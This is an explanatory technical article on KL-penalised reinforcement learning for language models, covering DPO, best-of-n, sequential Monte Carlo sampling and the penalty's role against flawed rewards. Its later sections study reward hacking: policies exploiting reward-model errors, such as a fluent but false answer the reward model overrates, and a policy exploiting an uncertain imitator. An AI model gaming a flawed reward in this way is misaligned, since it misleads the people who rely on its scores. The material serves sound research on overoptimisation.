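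With a pass-or-fail checker, only the reference's success rate p is unknown. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) bounds the error in V by the error in p times the smaller of β(exp(1/β) − 1) and β/v, where v is a lower limit on p. A small β is therefore harmless on problems that the reference often solves, but it can cause large errors in V on problems that the reference rarely solves. For example, Cohen and colleagues give a reward of 0 for passing and −1 for failing, and at their β a problem with p = 0.1% has a V of −0.60. There is a 45% chance that 800 samples contain no success, in which case the estimate of V is −1.

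The same samples can be used to predict what training should achieve. *BASIS* (2026) estimates the expected reward of π* without training π* or sampling from it, by dividing the average of r exp(r/β) by the average of exp(r/β), both under π0. In the example this gives 1.549. Subtracting V and dividing by β gives the divergence that π* should have from the reference, 0.680 nats. A trainer could compare both predictions with the trained model's reward and divergence, and could repeat the calculation for other values of β without drawing more samples, as long as the batch contains the responses that carry most of the weight in these averages.

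### Direct preference optimisation

When the data consist of comparisons between pairs, a trainer can avoid V altogether. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the derivation. It starts by solving the formula for π* for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + V.

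The preference model described at the start uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same V, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(β log(π*(y1)/π0(y1)) − β log(π*(y2)/π0(y2))).

DPO puts the trainable policy π in place of π* and adjusts it to give high probability to the choices people made. It needs no reward model and no new samples. In the example, β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) is 2.131 for C and −0.869 for A. These differ by 3, as do the rewards, so the predicted chance that a person prefers C to A is 95%. If the preference model is right and enough comparisons link all the responses, the best fit is π*.

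However, the cancellation leaves the total probability of the compared responses undetermined. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) shows that multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same number doesn't change the loss. Suppose people compare only B with C. DPO then fixes the odds of C against B at 1.48, but A can have any probability below 1. The target policy, which gives A 29% of the time, and a policy that gives A 90% of the time fit the comparisons equally well, but their J values are 0.869 and 0.056. For real text, nearly all possible responses are like A, because nobody has compared them with anything.

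*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this "likelihood underdetermination" and traces it to an oversimplified regulariser in the loss. Restoring the full regulariser fixes the absolute probabilities, but computing it requires summing over all responses, so the paper uses an approximation.

DPO's accuracy on comparisons is also easy to misread. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO's prediction depends on which response's probability has risen more relative to the reference. The policy with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 therefore counts as preferring C to A, because C is four times as probable as before and A is rarer, even though the policy still produces A two and a half times as often as C.

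DPO doesn't provide J or V either, because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so measuring the gap requires a separate reward model. The constant also affects training when the data are unpaired. Li and colleagues had this problem because their teacher received different written feedback on each response, so no two responses had the same prompt. They subtract a running estimate of the constant, halfway between the average log ratios (times β) of good and bad responses.

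### Sampling from the target without training

A trainer can see what π* would write by sampling from it directly. The rejection sampler described earlier produces exact samples, but it requires knowing the highest possible reward, r_max, and takes exp((r_max − V)/β) draws on average per accepted response. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises that average from 8.4 to 20.

An approximation that takes less compute is to draw a fixed-size batch from π0 and pick one response from it with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This approaches π* as the batch grows, but with ten draws it picks C 26% of the time instead of 42%, again because many batches contain no C.

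*Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT* (Du, Li et al., 2025) trains on existing responses weighted by exp(r/β)/Z, much as Fan does, and reports results competitive with other methods. But its estimate of Z for a prompt includes the batch's answers to other prompts. The reference would almost never give those answers to this prompt, so a response's own term usually dominates the estimate. The response's weight is then close to 1 whatever its reward, which makes the method close to ordinary imitation.

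Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial responses in parallel and, before they are finished, copies the promising ones and drops the others. Of 1,000 partial responses in the two-token example, about 700 hedge and 300 start an answer. Selecting in proportion to exp(V(s)/β), where V(s) is the soft value of the prefix, changes these counts to about 294 and 706. The reference model then finishes the responses, turning about 118 of the 706 into C. A final selection with weights exp((r − V(s))/β) raises the number of C responses to about 421, which matches the target.

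In practice the soft values are estimates, perhaps from a predictor like the one in Q♯. The final weights correct for errors in these estimates, and the correction becomes exact as the number of copies grows to infinity. The method also gives an estimate of Z that is right on average, though the log of that estimate is again too low on average. The method's advantage over plain sampling depends on recognising a good response early. If nothing distinguishes the beginning of a rare excellent response, the method will usually discard it.

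Best-of-n, the simplest alternative, draws n responses from π0 and keeps the one with the highest reward. The choice depends only on how the rewards rank, so raising C's reward from 3 to 30 would not change which response is kept. The table compares best-of-n's expected reward with that of the target distribution, which has the highest expected reward possible at the same divergence from π0.

| n | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL to π0 | Expected reward | Best possible at that KL |
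|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.240, 0.574, 0.185 | 0.46 | 1.13 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 0.003, 0.437, 0.560 | 1.58 | 2.12 | 2.28 |

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, whatever the rewards. This bound is about 1.8 nats for n = 16, so best-of-n moves the policy only modestly unless n is very large.

For pass-or-fail rewards with ties broken at random, best-of-n is exactly the target distribution for some β. It succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n and keeps the reference's probability ratios among correct answers. When p = 10%, best-of-8 is correct 57% of the time, which corresponds to β = 0.40. When p = 1%, best-of-8 corresponds to β = 0.47, so with n fixed, β varies slightly between prompts.

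### A wrong target or a poor fit

Suppose users complain that a model gives too many vague answers like A. If its probabilities for the three answers are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the regularised rewards differ and the gap to the optimum is 0.132, so more training should cut A's share from 50% to 29%. If the model has already reached π*, all three regularised rewards are 0.869, and reducing A's share further would require changing the reward, β or the reference policy, because more training can't help.

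Sampling helps tell these cases apart when a reliable estimate of V is unavailable. The trainer can draw a large batch of responses from π0, select some with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and read the selected ones. If these share the trained model's fault, the fault is in the target. Otherwise, either the model fits the target poorly or the batch missed the responses that cause the fault.

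A model may fit poorly because it can't represent π*, even when the optimiser works well. The earlier model that cannot distinguish B from C can reach a J of at most 0.609. For such models, the choice of loss also matters because, as Zhang notes, the squared loss and J can have different optima. With reference samples and V fixed at its true value, minimising the squared loss gives this model probabilities of 0.315, 0.571 and 0.114, with a J of 0.599. Fitting the constant along with the policy happens to recover the best J here, and the fitted constant is 0.609, well below V. This constant could be mistaken for a good estimate of V, but the regularised rewards of B and C still differ by 2, which shows that the model has not reached π*.

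The size of the gap can also mislead, because it is β times the policy's divergence from π*. Suppose π* splits all its probability evenly among 100 equally good answers to a prompt, and training has collapsed the policy to one of them. The policy's divergence from π* is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, but at β = 0.001 its J is within 0.005 of V. Dividing the gap by β reveals the collapse, provided that the estimates of J and V are accurate to well under 0.005.

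## Judging whether the penalty protects against a flawed reward

The bound takes the reward r as given, so a policy can reach π* and still write bad answers. Many trainers use the KL penalty to guard against a faulty reward model, but justifying that use requires a separate argument, part of which comes from the same inequality.

### How far training can raise the error

Let g(y) be the true reward, the score that a response deserves, and let e(y) = r(y) − g(y) be the error in the measured reward. The inequality J ≤ V holds for any function of the response, so it also holds for e. With a positive number b in place of β, it becomes

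E_π[e(y)] − b KL(π‖π0) ≤ b log E_π0[exp(e(y)/b)].

The inequality is true for every positive b, so we can pick the most useful value, even if it differs from the coefficient used in training.

Suppose the errors under π0 average m and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is then at most m + σ²/(2b), which gives

E_π[e(y)] − m ≤ b KL(π‖π0) + σ²/(2b).

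The limit is tightest at b = σ/√(2 KL), where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2 KL). With σ = 0.5 and a divergence of 8 nats, b is 0.125 and each term is 1.0, so training can raise the average error by at most 2.0.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this bound for the reward, and the same proof works for the error. A second version of the bound adds a term c KL to cover tails that fall more slowly, like those of an exponential distribution. The slower the tail falls, the larger c is. With c = 0.25, the limit at a KL of 8 nats doubles to 4.0.

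The training coefficient β affects protection against a flawed reward only through the divergence it leads to. If a policy's J is at least as high as the reference's, its measured reward has risen by at least β KL. If the measured reward also has normal-like tails of scale s, the rise is at most s√(2 KL), so KL ≤ 2s²/β². For s = 1 and β = 0.5, the divergence is at most 8 nats. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the limit is two million nats, which is too loose to give any protection.

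### What the bound leaves open

The gain in true reward is the gain in measured reward minus the rise in error. Suppose the error has risen by at most 2.0. If the measured reward has risen by 3.0, the true reward has risen by at least 1.0, but if the measured reward has risen by only 1.5, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.5.

It is also hard to find out what σ is. Suppose the model in the toy case sometimes writes a fourth response, F, which is fluent but false. Its probability under π0 is 0.001, taken from A's share. F's true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 6. The rewards of A, B and C are correct. Here is π* for several values of β:

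| β | Probability of F | Measured reward | True reward | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.001 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.145 | 2.19 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | 5.60 | 0.34 | 5.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 6.91 |

The measured reward rises from each row of the table to the next, but the true reward peaks at about 1.36, near β = 0.9, and then falls to zero. This decline is overoptimisation, and it happens here even with perfect training.

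The errors under π0 have a standard deviation of 0.19. Using that as σ limits the rise in average error to 0.29 at β = 1, but the actual rise is 0.86. The bound is still correct, but σ must satisfy its condition on the tails. Because F is rare and its error is large, the smallest σ that does so is 1.61, more than eight times the standard deviation. A trainer who checks 500 reference responses by hand has a 61% chance of finding no F, and would then conclude that the reward model makes no errors.

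### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the error e is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(e/b) is infinite for every b, so the error bound gives no limit. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed too, its soft value is infinite for every β and J has no maximum.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then gain any amount of measured reward at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

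The construction raises the total probability of all responses above a threshold without changing the relative probabilities of responses on either side. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, errors above a threshold t average 1.5t.

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it under π0 | New probability | Rise in average error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
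| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 150 | 0.003 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0001% | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

Each row has ten times the gain of the row before it and a smaller divergence, so neither a larger β nor a tighter limit on the divergence rules these policies out. The policies also barely improve the true reward. If the true reward has normal-like tails of scale 1, the second policy changes it by at most 0.08, by the error bound applied to g.

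The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would reach them. No run will sample a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by luck, although training could approach one through smaller steps. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They also point out that a model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The practical concern is that a reward model's scores may look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

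Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. The distribution for random token strings was less clear, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They then searched directly for token strings that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is a very small gain for that much divergence.

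This is reassuring about extreme scores from those two models. It is weaker evidence about errors because the researchers measured r rather than e. A sample of 16,000 would also probably miss anything as rare as one in a million. A pass-or-fail checker avoids the problem completely because its reward cannot exceed 1. Capping a learned reward also works, but it adds its own error if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are.

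### Why light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of π* grows without limit as β shrinks. The last step of their printed proof assumes the conclusion, but for tails lighter than every exponential the result follows from the formula for π*. (With exponential tails, V can become infinite at small β.)

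The factor exp((g + e)/β) is the product of exp(g/β) and exp(e/β). When the error e is independent of the true reward g, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of g, so the true rewards are distributed as if the trainer had used g alone with the same β. For example, if g and e are normal with variances of 0.75 and 0.25, the mean true reward at β = 0.25 rises by 3.0 with or without the error. The error only increases the divergence, from 6 nats to 8.

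Independence is the doubtful assumption. The reward model overrates F because F is fluent and false, so its error is large exactly where its true reward is low. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can do harm. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal, and the error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Selecting only responses with very high measured rewards then yields mostly mediocre responses with lucky errors. Their true reward approaches 1, however strict the selection. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but responses near the top of the noisy range need the least luck.)

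### Measurements of overoptimisation

The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements than they could buy from people, so they treated the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

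The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted constants, the curves were

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The second curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small divergences. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

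Nearly all the reinforcement learning runs had β = 0. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in one set of runs, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. At any given divergence, a penalised run had a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one, but the same gold score. The theory predicts the higher proxy score, but all of the extra reward was error. The penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of stopping the run early.

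This fits the error bound, which depends on the final divergence and not on how the trainer limited it. It also supports the doubts about the exact form of the penalty that Hilton, a co-author, expressed in the forum thread. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the divergence. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline.

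A newer study asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they prove that the true reward can rise by at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

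where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the familiar square root. The second comes from the number of responses that appear in the comparisons, at most 2M, because the data carry no information about the others. In this model, doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats of extra divergence. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%.

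Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. They also reweighted the same samples by exp(r/β), which approximates π* directly. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a curve in √M explained 80.3%. Peak gold score clearly rises slowly with more data, but the first two curves fit this proxy too similarly to tell which is right. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fits better than log M.

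Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow with log M, since a larger K risks overoptimisation, but their theory doesn't include that risk. Its proxy is the best estimate of the true reward given the data, so the expected true reward under any policy equals the expected proxy reward, and with extra divergence it levels off instead of falling. It would fall only if the proxy systematically overrated some responses, as real proxies do. They also trained no policies, and they located each peak using gold scores that an ordinary trainer doesn't have.

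Another approach is to penalise uncertainty about the reward. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, argue that the KL penalty is weak on some low-quality responses that the reward model has not learned to judge. They train several versions of the reward model and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose the versions agree on A, B and C but disagree about F, with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting 3 from F's reward lowers its share of π* at β = 0.5 from 88% to under 2%, and raises the true reward from 0.34 to 2.70. Zhai and colleagues report that the extra penalty reduced overoptimisation on summaries and question answering. The penalty cannot help if every version makes the same mistake, which could well happen when they all learn from the same comparisons.

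### When the reference is itself a guess

The argument for staying close to π0 assumes that π0 behaves acceptably. Often π0 only imitates a policy that people trust, such as that of careful human writers. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* examines what happens when the imitation is uncertain.

Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule the action out. The imitator is very good by the usual standard, since KL(trusted‖π0) is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator has no penalty, yet its divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. A policy can take the action half the time and still diverge from the imitator by only 1.6 nats. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a small divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the trusted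 policy, even when the imitator is close to the trusted policy.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns prior weight to every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates, with more weight on shorter programs. One hypothesis is that they behave normally until some unprecedented event and then start maximising the agent's reward. If its program is 100 bits longer than that of an ordinary hypothesis, its prior weight is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour until the event, so earlier data doesn't change the ratio. After the event, a policy that maximises reward has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats.

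That limit is a total for the rest of the agent's existence. Over 10,000 tokens, 69 nats averages less than 0.007 nats per token. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and the paper proves that this happens extremely slowly.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, and the theorem leaves the constant in the program length unspecified. The paper therefore also reports fine-tuning a policy with the open model Mixtral 8x7B as its reference. In that experiment, Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the policy exploited this. The paper describes the result as "not catastrophic, but it is bad".

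In the earlier robot experiments, the reference was too confident in unfamiliar situations. Here it is suitably uncertain, but it therefore gives some probability to actions the trusted people might not take, and the penalty does little to prevent them. The paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, and so gives little probability to anything those people might not do. The ideal version cannot be computed, and nobody has yet tested a practical version on this problem.

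### Training without the penalty

Several recipes for training reasoning models with automatic checkers omit the penalty. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, all variants of GRPO, and says they omit it because it may limit reasoning by keeping the model too close to its reference. The error argument also supports omitting it, because a checker that is always right has no error to exploit. Dropping the penalty also avoids running a second model on every response.

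Removing the KL penalty changes the objective little at the usual coefficient. With β = 0.001 and a reward of 0 or 1, the penalty lowers J by only 0.02 for a policy 20 nats from its reference. Removing it matters more when the effective coefficient is around 0.1.

The accuracy comparisons are hard to interpret. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, DAPO had a higher average over five mathematics benchmarks than GRPO, whose standard objective includes the penalty:

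| Starting model | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.7 | 53.9 |

But DAPO also changes how the algorithm limits updates and which prompts it uses, so the penalty may explain little of the difference. Shah and colleagues varied only β, which isolates the penalty's effect better, and found that performance fell as β rose.

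The main worry about training without a penalty is collapse. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024 was about to decline, though its training reward was still climbing. They then continued training from that checkpoint with several penalty coefficients, using the checkpoint as the reference. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped further improvement. Penalising divergence from the original base model made performance fall rapidly.

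Training and testing used the same standard of correctness, so the checker did not cause the failure. The model had learned habits that worked on the training problems but failed on new ones. The error bound does not protect against this, because it concerns wrong scores for responses to the training prompts.

*ARMOR* attributes this pattern to the direction of the divergence, because KL(π‖π0) does not heavily penalise a policy for dropping some of the reference's solutions. But the direction probably wasn't decisive. The loss in the main runs used the k3 estimator, whose average gradient for each token is that of the opposite divergence, KL(π0‖π). Runs with k2, which has the intended gradient for each token, showed the same pattern.

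Their own remedy has no penalty. It adds one correct response from the reference policy to each group of samples and trains a mixture of the two policies, which kept accuracy improving for longer. Lu and colleagues also delayed collapse without a penalty, by varying the wording of the instructions in the prompts. Huang and colleagues, who proposed conditional KL, found that less noisy estimates of each response's advantage reduced the loss of entropy, but the models they trained without any penalty still collapsed on Apex2025.

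Training on outdated samples is a stronger reason to keep the penalty. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty stabilised their asynchronous runs when they used a suitable estimator.

Forgetting is a separate concern. Lambert describes a 2025 experiment by Chu and others in which a model learned to navigate city streets using absolute directions such as "north" and was then tested with relative directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step with relative directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training on example answers lowered it to 1.3%. Lambert also discusses other work in which models that learned several tasks in sequence forgot less when trained with reinforcement learning. He attributes this to training on the model's own samples, which gives some protection even without a KL penalty.

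These studies compare reinforcement learning with imitation, so they don't show that removing the penalty is harmless. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. Ouyang and colleagues used one and still saw scores fall on public language benchmarks, so they added some of the original pretraining objective to restore them.

Use of the penalty currently varies with the source of the reward. Lambert writes in the 29 November 2026 edition of his textbook that most implementations of learning from human feedback still penalise divergence from a reference. Lu and colleagues write that dropping the penalty is common when checkers supply the reward for mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception because its developers kept the penalty and corrected its gradient.

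With a learned reward, it is worth limiting divergence. To set the limit, the trainer should have people, or a stronger model that played no part in training, score samples at several points in the run. If those scores begin to fall, the trainer should stop or raise β. With a reliable checker and fresh samples, β = 0 is a reasonable starting point, but the trainer then needs to test the model regularly on harder problems and unrelated tasks, because the training reward can keep rising while performance on both gets worse.
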